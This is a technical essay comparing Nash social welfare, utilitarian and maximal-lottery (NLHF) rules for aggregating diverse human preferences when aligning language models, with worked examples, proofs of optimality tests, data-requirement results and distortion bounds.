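Nobody can observe utilities directly, so their units and starting point are partly a matter of convention. The table below shows the choice between L and E again after three changes to these conventions.

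| Change | L | E | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | L, 6 to 5 | E, 6.25 to 5 | E, 2.5 to 1 |
| Party 1's utilities × 10 | (50, 1) | (25, 2.5) | L, 51 to 27.5 | E, 62.5 to 50 | E, 2.5 to 1 |
| Party 2's utilities × 10 | (5, 10) | (2.5, 25) | E, 27.5 to 15 | E, 62.5 to 50 | L, 5 to 2.5 |
| Everyone's utilities + 2 | (7, 3) | (4.5, 4.5) | L, 10 to 9 | L, 21 to 20.25 | E, 4.5 to 3 |

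Multiplying one party's utilities by 10 multiplies both products by 10, so it cannot change which is larger. The sum and the worst-off rule both reverse their rankings when party 2's units change. Zhong and colleagues note that Nash's rule is the only one in the family that is unaffected by such rescaling, a property they call independence of individual scales. This is because multiplying a party's utilities by $c$ multiplies its term in the isoelastic formula by $c^\alpha$, which changes the party's influence unless $\alpha$ is zero.

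Under Nash's rule, a party cannot gain influence merely because its annotators use bigger numbers. This is an advantage for language models. Moulin points out that a planner can compare people's distances from a facility on a common scale, but not their taste in cake or art. Preferences between two answers to a political question are much more like taste in art.

But how egalitarian the rule is depends largely on where the zero point of utility is set. Adding the same number $c$ to everyone's utilities makes the products $(5+c)(1+c)$ for L and $(2.5+c)^2$ for E, so L overtakes E once $c$ exceeds 1.25. When $c$ is very large, $\log(c+u)$ is close to $\log c + u/c$, so maximising the sum of logarithms is almost the same as maximising the sum of utilities. Subtracting a number has the opposite effect. If we subtract 1 from everyone's utilities, L is worth nothing to party 2, so its product is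 zero however much party 1 values it.

The utilitarian sum doesn't depend on the zero point, because adding a constant to one party's utilities raises the total equally for every option. Zhong and colleagues note that it is the only member of the family with this property. Developers therefore have to decide whether they would rather defend a choice of units or a choice of zero point.

Nash's rule cannot rank the options if every option gives someone a utility of zero. In one of Moulin's examples, an office must choose among six programmes of background music for five workers. Workers 1 and 5 get a utility of zero from any programme they dislike, and no programme pleases them both, so the product of utilities is zero for all six programmes, although they differ a good deal in how many people they please.

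### What the theorems assume

Nash avoided the problem in 1950 by multiplying gains over a fallback, and his four conditions apply to utilities measured in that way. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the approach from bargains to rankings of social alternatives. They call it a fundamental assumption that a distinguished alternative, the origin, is one of the worst states for every individual. They then prove that only Nash's function satisfies their criteria for a reasonable welfare function.

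Nash social welfare and maximal lotteries each have a uniqueness theorem, and the two theorems do not contradict each other. Brandl and Brandt's framework needs no zero point, but it leaves out how strongly people hold their preferences. Nakamura and Kaneko's theorem assumes a zero point, so anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept its conclusion. Neither theorem shows which kind of information developers ought to use.

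Nash sets the zero of utility at a fallback that may be quite comfortable for some of the parties, while Nakamura and Kaneko set it at an origin that is terrible for everyone.

### What could the zero be for a language model?

Zhong and colleagues give the bargaining version of the objective, with $u_i^0$ as party $i$'s utility from the disagreement outcome:

$$\max_\pi \prod_{i=1}^{M} \big(U_i(\pi) - u_i^0\big)^{1/M} \quad \text{with } U_i(\pi) > u_i^0 \text{ for every } i$$

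Adding 2 to all of a party's utilities now raises its disagreement utility by 2 as well, so the difference stays the same. The choice no longer depends on an arbitrary starting point, but it does depend on which outcome counts as disagreement.

One candidate for the disagreement point is the reference policy's answer. Suppose it serves party 1 fairly well and party 2 not at all, so the disagreement utilities are 2 and 0. The gains from L are then 3 and 1, with a product of 3, and those from E are 0.5 and 2.5, with a product of 1.25. L wins, but E would win if disagreement were worth zero to both. In a wage negotiation, one might accept that the side with the better alternative does better. When developers train a model, however, party 1 has made no credible threat to leave. It may have the better fallback only because more of the training text came from people like its members, and using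 the reference policy as the disagreement point would preserve that advantage.

A refusal to answer is a more neutral candidate, and for many prompts it seems the natural one. But if a party prefers a refusal to any answer, as some people would for a question about making weapons, no policy gives every party a gain, and the bargaining formula has no solution. Developers could have the model refuse in such cases, but then any party could veto an answer, even if its objection were unreasonable.

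The third candidate follows Nakamura and Kaneko and uses the worst possible response as the zero. Almost any sensible answer improves on it for everyone, so no one has a veto. But a language model can produce extraordinarily bad text. If the zero lies far below every response that developers would seriously consider, the utilities of those responses are all large and similar, and the rule behaves much like the utilitarian sum.

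None of the three works for every prompt. A refusal is probably the easiest to defend for ordinary disagreements of taste and opinion, because the model can produce it and it does not depend on what the reference model learned.

### A test for the best policy

Developers who have settled on a zero point can check whether a policy $\pi$ maximises Nash social welfare by comparing it with every alternative $q$. Assume that all the utilities are non-negative and that $\pi$ gives every party a positive expected utility. Then $\pi$ is best if and only if

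$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(\pi)} \le 1 \quad \text{for every policy } q.$$

To see why passing the test is enough, use the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$:

$$\sum_i w_i \log \frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(\pi)} \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(\pi)} - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

The left side is the objective for $q$ minus the objective for $\pi$, so no $q$ does better. (If $q$ leaves a party with zero, its objective is minus infinity and it is certainly no better.)

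For the other direction, suppose $\pi$ is best and consider a policy that follows $q$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$ otherwise. Party $i$'s expected utility is then $(1-\varepsilon)U_i(\pi) + \varepsilon U_i(q)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the objective changes with $\varepsilon$ at the rate

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i(q) - U_i(\pi)}{U_i(\pi)} \;=\; \sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(\pi)} - 1$$

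If this were positive, a small step towards $q$ would improve on $\pi$, which is impossible. So the average ratio is at most 1.

As with the linear program for the von Neumann winner, it is enough to check single responses. Take the policy that always gives E. Against it, L scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(5/2.5 + 1/2.5) = 1.2$, which is more than 1. So E has a larger product than L, but a mixture of the two does better still. The best mixture gives L a third of the time. The parties' expected utilities are then $10/3$ and 2, with a product of about 6.67 against 6.25 for E alone. Both responses now pass exactly:

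$$\text{L: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5}{10/3} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{E: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2.5}{10/3} + \frac{2.5}{2}\right) = 1$$

Mixtures also soften the effect of moving the zero point. Adding 2 to everyone's utilities raises the probability of L in the best mixture from 1/3 to 3/5. Multiplying one party's utilities by 10 leaves that probability at 1/3.

### The two tests side by side

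A von Neumann winner satisfies a condition of the same form. Let $P_i(q \succ \pi)$ be the probability that party $i$ prefers a response drawn from $q$ to one drawn from $\pi$, and let the weights be the parties' shares of the population.

| | Nash social welfare | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, for every $q$ | $\sum_i w_i\,U_i(q)/U_i(\pi) \le 1$ | $\sum_i w_i\,P_i(q \succ \pi) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$ |
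| What a party contributes | A ratio of utilities, with no upper limit | A vote between 0 and 1 |
| Score of an exact copy of $\pi$ | 1 | ½ |
| Can two policies each fail against the other? | Yes | No |

Under both conditions, no alternative does better on average than a copy of the policy would, but they average different quantities. The Nash condition averages utility ratios, so a party whose utility would be ten times higher under the alternative contributes 10. The von Neumann condition averages votes, so the same party contributes at most 1, just as it would if its utility rose only slightly.

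In the 51/49 population, this can make the two rules choose opposite answers. Suppose the people who prefer A value it at 1.1 and B at 1, while those who prefer B value it at 3 and A at 1. Always answering A passes the von Neumann test, because only 49% prefer B, but fails Nash's test, because B scores 0.51 × (1/1.1) + 0.49 × 3 ≈ 1.93. Always answering B fails the von Neumann test but passes Nash's, because A scores 0.51 × 1.1 + 0.49 × (1/3) ≈ 0.72. If the two groups' strengths of preference were swapped, both tests would favour A.

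In the last row of the table, L scores 1.2 against a policy that always gives E, but E scores 1.5 against a policy that always gives L. Two options can't both win a majority vote against each other, but both can score above 1 here because a positive number and its inverse always average at least 1. A score above 1 therefore means that some step from $\pi$ towards $q$ would raise the product, not necessarily that $q$ itself has a higher product than $\pi$.

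### Zhong and colleagues' algorithm

The calculations so far take utilities as known. Zhong and colleagues estimate them from each party's comparisons and build the uncertainty of the estimates into the choice of policy. They assume that party $m$'s utility from response $y$ to prompt $s$ is

$$R_m(s,y) = \theta_m^\top \phi(s,y) + C_0$$

where $\phi(s,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, such as the last internal layer of a pretrained model, and $\theta_m$ says how much party $m$ cares about each of them. The parties' comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The algorithm has four steps:

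1. Estimate all the $\theta_m$ together, on the assumption that they are combinations of a small number $r$ of shared directions. Every party's comparisons help to find the directions, and each party's own comparisons determine how it weighs them.
2. For each party, form a confidence set of the values of $\theta_m$ that remain plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy by its Nash social welfare under the least favourable plausible values.
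4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the third step guards against policies that look good only because there is little data on them. Suppose policy X gives two parties estimated utilities of 4 and 2, each of which could be 0.2 too high, and policy Y gives them 5 and 2, each of which could be 1.5 too high. Y has the larger estimated product, 10 against 8. In the worst plausible case, X scores 3.8 × 1.8 = 6.84 and Y scores only 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the algorithm chooses X.

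With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, Zhong and colleagues prove that the welfare lost through estimation is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $C^*$ is large if the comparisons reveal little about the responses that the best policy would give. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The same rate applies to the utilitarian and worst-off objectives, so developers gain no statistical advantage by choosing one over another. The guarantee is relative to the best deterministic policy, which gives each prompt a single fixed response, so it says nothing about the extra welfare available from mixtures like the one of L and E.

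The constant $C_0$ keeps every utility positive and in practice sets the zero point. It cancels out whenever the formula compares two responses, so no number of comparisons could reveal its value. Zhong and colleagues say that different constants may lead to different best policies and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

### The simulation

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with three prompts, nine possible responses and 24 parties. The parties formed three groups of eight, with nearly identical preferences within each group. Each group had its own favourite response, a fourth response was a compromise that all three groups liked moderately, and the other five were worse. With nine responses to each of three prompts, there were $9^3 = 729$ deterministic policies, few enough to check them all. Every party compared the first eight responses with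 the ninth. Half the parties supplied between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half supplied twice as many. Zhong and colleagues repeated every setting 100 times.

Their method lost less Nash social welfare than all three alternatives at every sample size. One alternative estimated each party's utilities separately and improved with more data. The other two pooled all the comparisons into one reward model, weighting either each comparison or each party equally, and their losses did not go away with more data.

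The set-up is simple enough to work out what the pooled models get wrong. The table gives the utilities of a typical member of each group under three policies, ignoring the small differences within groups.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's favourite on every prompt | 11.83 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 9.11 |
| The compromise on every prompt | 9.25 | 9.25 | 9.00 | 9.17 |
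| Each group's favourite on one prompt | 9.33 | 9.25 | 9.08 | 9.22 |

The policy with the highest Nash social welfare alternates between the groups' favourites. Given enough data, a pooled model always picks the compromise instead, because the compromise beats the ninth response in about 84% of all comparisons, while each group's favourite does so in only about 74%. In Zhong and colleagues' opening example, pooling made the compromise impossible to identify. Here pooling identifies the compromise but misses the slightly better alternating policy, because a single score for each response does not record which group has already had its favourite.

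The difference between 9.17 and 9.22 is small partly because $C_0$, which is 8.5 in this simulation, makes up most of every utility. Raising $C_0$ to 100 would change the winner, because giving group 1 its favourite on every prompt would have a geometric mean of 100.76 and taking turns would have 100.72. The other two groups would then never get their favourite, even though the simulated comparisons would be the same with either constant.

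The policy of taking turns narrowly fails the optimality test, because replacing group 2's favourite with group 1's scores about 1.003, just over the limit. A policy that sometimes made this replacement at random would therefore do very slightly better than any of the 729.

The simulation is good evidence that sharing information between parties helps. With 150 comparisons from the smaller parties, the average estimation error was 0.399 when the parties shared directions and 0.622 when they did not. With 3,000 comparisons, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225. The theoretical bound alone would not predict this improvement. For $d = 24$, $r = 3$ and $M = 24$, its first two terms add up to about 38, while the corresponding term for separate estimation is 24. These figures ignore constant factors, but they suggest that the method works better in small problems than the theory guarantees.

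The implications for real models are less clear. The artificial parties fit the assumed formula exactly, and Zhong and colleagues could compare their confidence sets with the true preferences, which is impossible with human annotators. The paper gives the multiplier for the size of those sets as 2.6 in one place and 2.4 in another. At 2.4, the sets contained the true values for all 24 parties at once in about 99% of runs. Zhong and colleagues did not train a language model and list scaling up as future work.

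### Other work with this family of rules

Zhong and colleagues credit earlier work by Bakker and colleagues, who in 2022 used isoelastic welfare functions to combine people's diverse preferences when fine-tuning language models to find agreement among them. In the simulation, the best policy for Nash social welfare also did better than the pooled model on average utility and for the worst-off party, which Zhong and colleagues regard as consistent with Bakker and colleagues' findings. If that pattern is general, the exact choice of $\alpha$ matters less than keeping the parties' preferences separate.

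Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, worked on the problem at the same time as Zhong and colleagues. They learn a reward model for each person and combine the models using a family of rules that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. They also propose a different kind of feedback, in which each annotator divides probability among several answers according to how much they like each one. They show that combining these probabilities is equivalent to combining rewards under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among many answers.

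A method that uses a geometric mean can multiply either annotators' opinions about each answer or the utility they get from the whole policy, and the two can favour different answers. Suppose one annotator gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The geometric means of these probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the middle answer is the most likely. If the same numbers are utilities instead, the policy that maximises the product of *expected* utilities gives the first and last answers half the time each, which is worth 0.35 to both annotators. It never gives the middle answer, which is worth only 0.3 to each. Plackett–Luce probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the reward, so multiplying them is equivalent to adding the rewards. A developer who thinks of the reward as the utility would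 therefore call the first calculation utilitarian.

Park and colleagues also consider annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own view. They assume that each annotator wants the combined opinion to be close to their own and dislikes paying costs. They design costs that make honest reporting the best strategy, and under these assumptions their way of combining opinions maximises social welfare.

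Zhong and colleagues describe several more recent papers. Xiong and Singh (2025) developed a more efficient way to optimise non-linear objectives like Nash's for several groups. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed parties with preferences that vary according to information about each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) analysed several methods for combining preferences, including the pessimistic welfare rule, and showed that they need not be strategyproof, so a party can sometimes do better by lying about its preferences.

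In the choice between L and E, for example, party 2 cannot gain by multiplying all its utilities by 10. But if it claims that L is worth 0.1 to it instead of 1, the best mixture gives L only about 2% of the time instead of a third, and party 2's true expected utility rises from 2 to about 2.47. Independence of individual scales protects against a party that exaggerates all its utilities equally, but not against one that exaggerates how close a response comes to being worthless.

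## Can both be computed from the same human feedback?

The von Neumann winner depends only on what share of people prefer each response to each other response, so developers don't need to know who made which comparison, and nobody needs to make more than one. Nash social welfare depends on how much each party benefits, so developers also need to know which comparisons came from the same party and how strongly that party prefers one response to another. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference datasets usually don't keep annotator identifiers and may hold only one either-or answer from each person. Such data is enough to compute the von Neumann winner, but generally not Nash social welfare.

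Some datasets don't contain enough information even for NLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the rest as noise. The majority's choices are enough to find a Condorcet winner, but not to find the maximal lottery when those choices form a cycle. In the earlier example with a reworded answer, the margins were 0.002, 0.002 and 0.02, and the maximal lottery gave the three responses probabilities of 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12. If developers had kept only the majority's choices, the three margins would have looked equal and each response would have received a probability of 1/3.

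### What pooling hides

In Zhong and colleagues' example, half the people value responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison ties, as it would if everyone valued all three responses at ½ and chose at random. NLHF therefore treats the two populations identically, and every lottery is a von Neumann winner in both. But always answering A gives a Nash product of ¼ in the indifferent population and zero in the divided one.

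Recording who belongs to which half would reveal the two rankings, but not the best policy. Let $m$ be the value that both halves place on B. Always answering B gives each half $m$, and tossing a coin between A and C gives each half ½. B therefore has the larger product if $m$ is above ½, the coin toss does if $m$ is below ½, and they tie if $m$ is exactly ½, as in Zhong and colleagues' version. The rankings are the same for every $m$ between 0 and 1, so developers who know only the rankings can't tell which policy has the larger product.

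Inconsistent answers can supply the missing number, $m$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, members of the first half choose A over B with probability $\sigma(1-m)$ and B over C with probability $\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both probabilities are 62% if $m$ is 0.5, but they are 52% and 71% if $m$ is 0.9. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm learns the intensity of each party's preferences from how consistently that party chooses.

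This works only if consistency reflects intensity. People may all prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake and still hardly care about the difference. Disagreement within a party causes a different error. If its members hold opposite views, their comparisons look like those of an indifferent party. Dividing the population into parties therefore solves the pooling problem only if each party's members mostly agree.

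### One comparison per person

Pooled comparisons don't always reveal even which response has the higher average utility. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer X to Y by 1 unit of utility, and one third prefer Y to X by about 3.23. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, X wins exactly half the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Yet Y's average utility is higher by about 0.41. Halpern and colleagues explain that such cases exist whenever the formula linking utility differences to choices is not linear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

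Votes don't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. A preference of strength 1 raises the chance of choosing the better response 23 percentage points above a coin toss, and a preference of strength 3 raises it by 45 points, only about twice as much. If that chance rose in proportion to the difference in utility, these distortions would disappear and the pooled vote would measure the average difference in utility.

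Ge and colleagues nevertheless prove that one comparison per person is enough to maximise average utility. They can do so because they assume much more:

- A list of $d$ features describes each response, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.
- Each person's list of weights, $\theta$, has length 1.
- Developers can choose pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features they like.

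In the simplest version, people also answer without any noise. Represent a comparison by the direction $q$ in which the first response differs from the second. For one person, take all possible directions and average those in which they choose the first response, counting the others as zero. By symmetry, this average must point the same way as the person's own weights, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \ge 0\}\,q\big] = c_d\,\theta,$$

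where $c_d$ depends only on the number of features (with two features, it is $1/\pi$). Averaging over people gives $c_d$ times the average person's weights, which is all that is needed to find the response with the highest average utility. Each person can contribute just one randomly chosen comparison, and the number of people needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$.

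Here intensity is inferred from trade-offs. Someone who would accept a much longer answer to get a slightly more formal one must care a lot about formality relative to length. But trade-offs can't show whether one person cares more than another about everything, so the answer is fixed by assuming that each person's weight vector has length 1. This assumption can change which policy has the highest average utility, but it doesn't affect Nash social welfare's choice of policy, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which policy has the largest product.

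Nash social welfare has a different problem. Suppose that half of one population wants formal answers, the other half wants informal ones just as much, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, half want long answers, half want short ones just as much, and nobody cares about formality. Any comparison between two responses splits 50–50 in both populations. Suppose also that every response has a base utility of 2, and that a very formal or very long answer adds 1 for people who want that trait and subtracts 1 for people who want the opposite.

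| | Formal answer: utilities | Product | Long answer: utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over formality | 3 and 1 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Divided over length | 2 and 2 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 3 |

The average utility is 2 in every case, so applying the utilitarian rule doesn't require distinguishing the populations. Nash's rule selects the long answer in the first population and the formal answer in the second. Ge and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that single comparisons are not enough to determine how widely utilities are spread.

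Without the base utility of 2, half the people in each divided population would get a negative utility. Ge and colleagues' model has no such constant, so two people with exactly opposite weights can't both get a positive utility from the same response. Their proof implies that single comparisons reveal everything about a population except how many such opposites cancel each other out. If some response gives everyone a positive utility, there are no such opposites, and one comparison per person is in principle enough even for Nash social welfare. But developers would then have to accept the model's zero point, a response whose features are all zero.

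### Two comparisons from the same person

Collecting a second answer from each person changes what can be computed from the feedback. The table shows how often each pair of answers would occur if each person in Zhong and colleagues' example compared both A with B and B with C.

| Answers | Everyone indifferent | Divided, with Bradley–Terry noise | Divided, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 25% | 26.5% | 50% |
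| B over A, C over B | 25% | 26.5% | 50% |
| A over B, C over B | 25% | 23.5% | 0% |
| B over A, B over C | 25% | 23.5% | 0% |

In each column, A and B tie overall, and so do B and C. The populations differ only in how each person's two answers are linked. To tell the populations apart, developers need to keep each person's two answers together, but they don't need to know anyone's name or group. When answers are noisy, the difference is small. The first two rows add up to 53% in the divided population instead of 50%, and it takes about 1,100 people for this difference to reach two standard errors.

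Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of preferences in the population. Their results for several comparisons also extend to noisy answers, including Bradley–Terry ones. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied a similar problem with Bradley–Terry responses. Halpern and colleagues summarise both papers as finding that one comparison per annotator is not enough for egalitarian objectives, but that two are enough under mild structural conditions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) describes the richer feedback in Chidambaram and colleagues' paper as ternary or ranking-based. The two descriptions are compatible because ranking three responses answers several pairwise comparisons at once.

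These results assume unlimited data, and a finite sample can need to be enormous. Ge and colleagues describe the population by its moments, of which the first is the average, the second captures spread, and higher ones capture finer detail. With ten features, their formula for estimating the fourth moment gives roughly 600,000/ε² people if each makes four comparisons, and over 10¹⁵/ε² if each makes only two, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. These are upper limits on the number of people needed, so smaller samples may be enough. But they suggest that developers should ask each annotator many questions rather than the theoretical minimum of two.

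Nash social welfare may need many moments. If everyone's utility from a response lies in a known range and $r$ is the highest value in that range divided by the lowest, Ge and colleagues show that $k$ moments determine the average logarithm of utility to within

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}-1}{k+1}\left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{r}+1}\right)^k.$$

(The paper inverts the ratio, which would make the bound negative.) If utilities range from 1 to 9, four moments limit the error to 0.025, or about 2.5% of the geometric mean. If they range from 1 to 100, the same accuracy takes 16 moments. Data requirements are therefore greatest when some people get close to nothing, which is also when the choice between Nash's product and the sum matters most.

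### Asking about intensity directly

Developers could also ask people whether they strongly prefer one response. In Zhong and colleagues' example, nobody in the indifferent population would report a strong preference between A and C, while everyone in the divided population might. Ge and colleagues prove that one such graded comparison per person can determine the whole distribution of preferences, provided everyone applies the same cut-off to utility differences when deciding what counts as "strongly". Many datasets already record graded preferences, they note, but collecting and using them properly is not straightforward. They leave open how many people would be needed.

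Another simple change is to let annotators say they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* studies whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. Random choices by indifferent people do not harm NLHF, but they hide who is indifferent, which developers need to know to compute Nash social welfare.

Response times can also carry information about the strength of someone's preference, as Halpern and colleagues note, and collecting them requires no extra questions. People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better to them. But they also take longer over long texts and difficult subjects, so developers would have to separate hesitation from reading time.

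### What NLHF guarantees about average utility

NLHF doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, but it does limit distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the policy's average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$, so a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices.

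They prove that NLHF has a distortion of exactly

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The proof is short. The von Neumann winner $\pi$ wins at least half the time against every policy, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest where the two utilities are equal, with a slope of ¼, and it flattens as the difference grows. Gölz and colleagues use this to put a straight line above it:

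$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar U(\pi) - \ell\,\bar U(\pi^*)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

Here $\bar U$ is average utility over the population, and $\ell$ is the average slope of the curve out to the largest possible difference. Rearranging gives $\bar U(\pi^*)/\bar U(\pi) \le 1/(4\ell)$, which is the formula above. The same argument applies when both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, since no policy in that set beats the set's von Neumann winner.

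No other method can guarantee more with one comparison per person. For example, suppose $\eta$ is 5 and about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but each minority member shifts the pooled vote only about four times as much as a majority member does. Because the majority is four times as large, every pair of responses ties, and the pooled data doesn't show which response is special. With many responses, any method will almost certainly miss it and get about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

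If each person makes several comparisons, a method that links each person's answers might find the special response. NLHF doesn't link them, and Gölz and colleagues show that its worst case stays the same however many comparisons each person makes. Extra answers from the same people help to estimate the pooled shares, but NLHF doesn't use the information that would be most valuable for welfare, which is which answers came from the same person.

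### How reward learning compares

Gölz and colleagues' proof for reward learning uses the straight-line approximation twice, so its upper bound on distortion is the square of the figure for NLHF.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF distortion | Upper bound for reward learning, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
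| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for reward learning could be lower than the values in the last column, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice as bad as NLHF.

A limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy can make reward learning far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three responses. For $\eta = 10$, nearly everyone values $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, but two people in every 10,000 value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Almost every comparison collected involves $c$. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ wins slightly more often because those few people prefer it. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, even though $a$ has about 500 times its average utility. If the reference policy almost never gives $c$, and the trained policy must stay close to it, training can only choose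 between $a$ and $b$, and it chooses $b$. In this example, NLHF's distortion cannot exceed 5.

For this to happen, $c$ must appear in the comparison pool about 21,000 times as often as either of the others, while the reference policy hardly ever produces it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this kind of mismatch causes the exponential growth in distortion. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. If the comparison data come from the reference policy, the distortion is at most proportional to $\eta$, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, it also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. So NLHF's clearest advantage in average utility is that it doesn't depend on which comparisons the developers collected. The advantage may be modest when they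 collect comparisons from the model they are about to train.

None of these guarantees covers the product of utilities. Suppose 51% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. NLHF always chooses A, which has the highest possible average utility, 0.51, so its distortion here is 1, the lowest possible. But its Nash social welfare is zero because 49% of people get nothing, whereas a coin toss between A and B would give everyone an expected utility of 0.5. No bound on distortion can therefore guarantee a Nash social welfare above zero.

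### When the von Neumann winner maximises the sum

With two equally large parties, the connection between NLHF and the utilitarian sum can be exact. Suppose both parties choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which they value response $y$ above $y'$, with a negative number if they prefer $y'$. Then

$$P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\big(\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)\big).$$

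Since $\sigma(-b) = 1 - \sigma(b)$, this is at least ½ exactly when $\sigma(a) \ge \sigma(-b)$, which means $a + b \ge 0$. One response therefore beats another exactly when its rewards have the larger sum, so no cycle is possible. If a single response has the largest sum, it is the Condorcet winner and NLHF always gives it.

Suppose the lopsided response L is worth 5 to one party and 1 to the other, while the even response E is worth 2.5 to each. L is then worth 2.5 more than E to the first party and 1.5 less to the second, so it wins 55% of the pooled comparisons and NLHF always gives L. Nash social welfare is higher for E than for L, and the mixture that maximises it gives L only a third of the time. If both parties answered without noise, the vote would tie and every lottery over L and E would be a von Neumann winner. The noise in people's answers therefore lets the intensity of their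 preferences influence NLHF, but it pushes the result towards maximising the sum of the two parties' values rather than Nash's product.

Three equal parties are enough to break the connection. Suppose the first two prefer $y$ to $y'$ by 1 each, and the third prefers $y'$ by 3. The sum favours $y'$ by 1, but $y$ wins the vote:

$$\tfrac13\big(\sigma(1) + \sigma(1) + \sigma(-3)\big) = \tfrac13(0.731 + 0.731 + 0.047) \approx 0.503$$

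With two parties, the stronger preference always outweighs the weaker one, however much the curve flattens. But with three, one party's strong preference has to outweigh the weaker preferences of the other two, and the flattening prevents that.

The result also depends on the size of the differences. If all three were a tenth as large, $y$ would win only 49.2% of comparisons, and NLHF would choose $y'$, which has the higher total utility. If they were ten times as large, $y$ would win 66.7%, as in a majority vote. NLHF therefore behaves like the utilitarian rule when preferences are so weak that people answer almost at random, and like majority rule when people answer consistently. This explains why the distortion bound grows with $\eta$.

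### Can people gain by answering dishonestly?

So far we have assumed, as Zhong and colleagues do, that everyone answers honestly. But Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that welfare-maximising RLHF need not be strategyproof. They also analyse a trade-off between truthful feedback and high collective welfare.

A party can exploit this without reporting any utilities, by choosing its favorite more consistently than its true preferences warrant. If party 2 answers honestly, it chooses E over L about 82% of the time. If it chooses E 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that its preference is twice as strong. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm adds a fixed constant to every utility. If the constant is 1.75, halfway between party 2's two utilities, L now appears to be worth 0.25 to party 2 instead of 1, and E appears to be worth 3.25 instead of 2.5. The mixture with the largest product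 then gives L about 4% of the time instead of a third of the time. Nash's rule would be unaffected if exaggerating multiplied all of party 2's utilities by the same number, but it doesn't, because the constant stays the same.

Maximal lotteries are open to manipulation as well. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, only one kind of randomised voting rule based on rankings is strategyproof and never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another. It draws a voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. Maximal lotteries don't work this way, so voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings.

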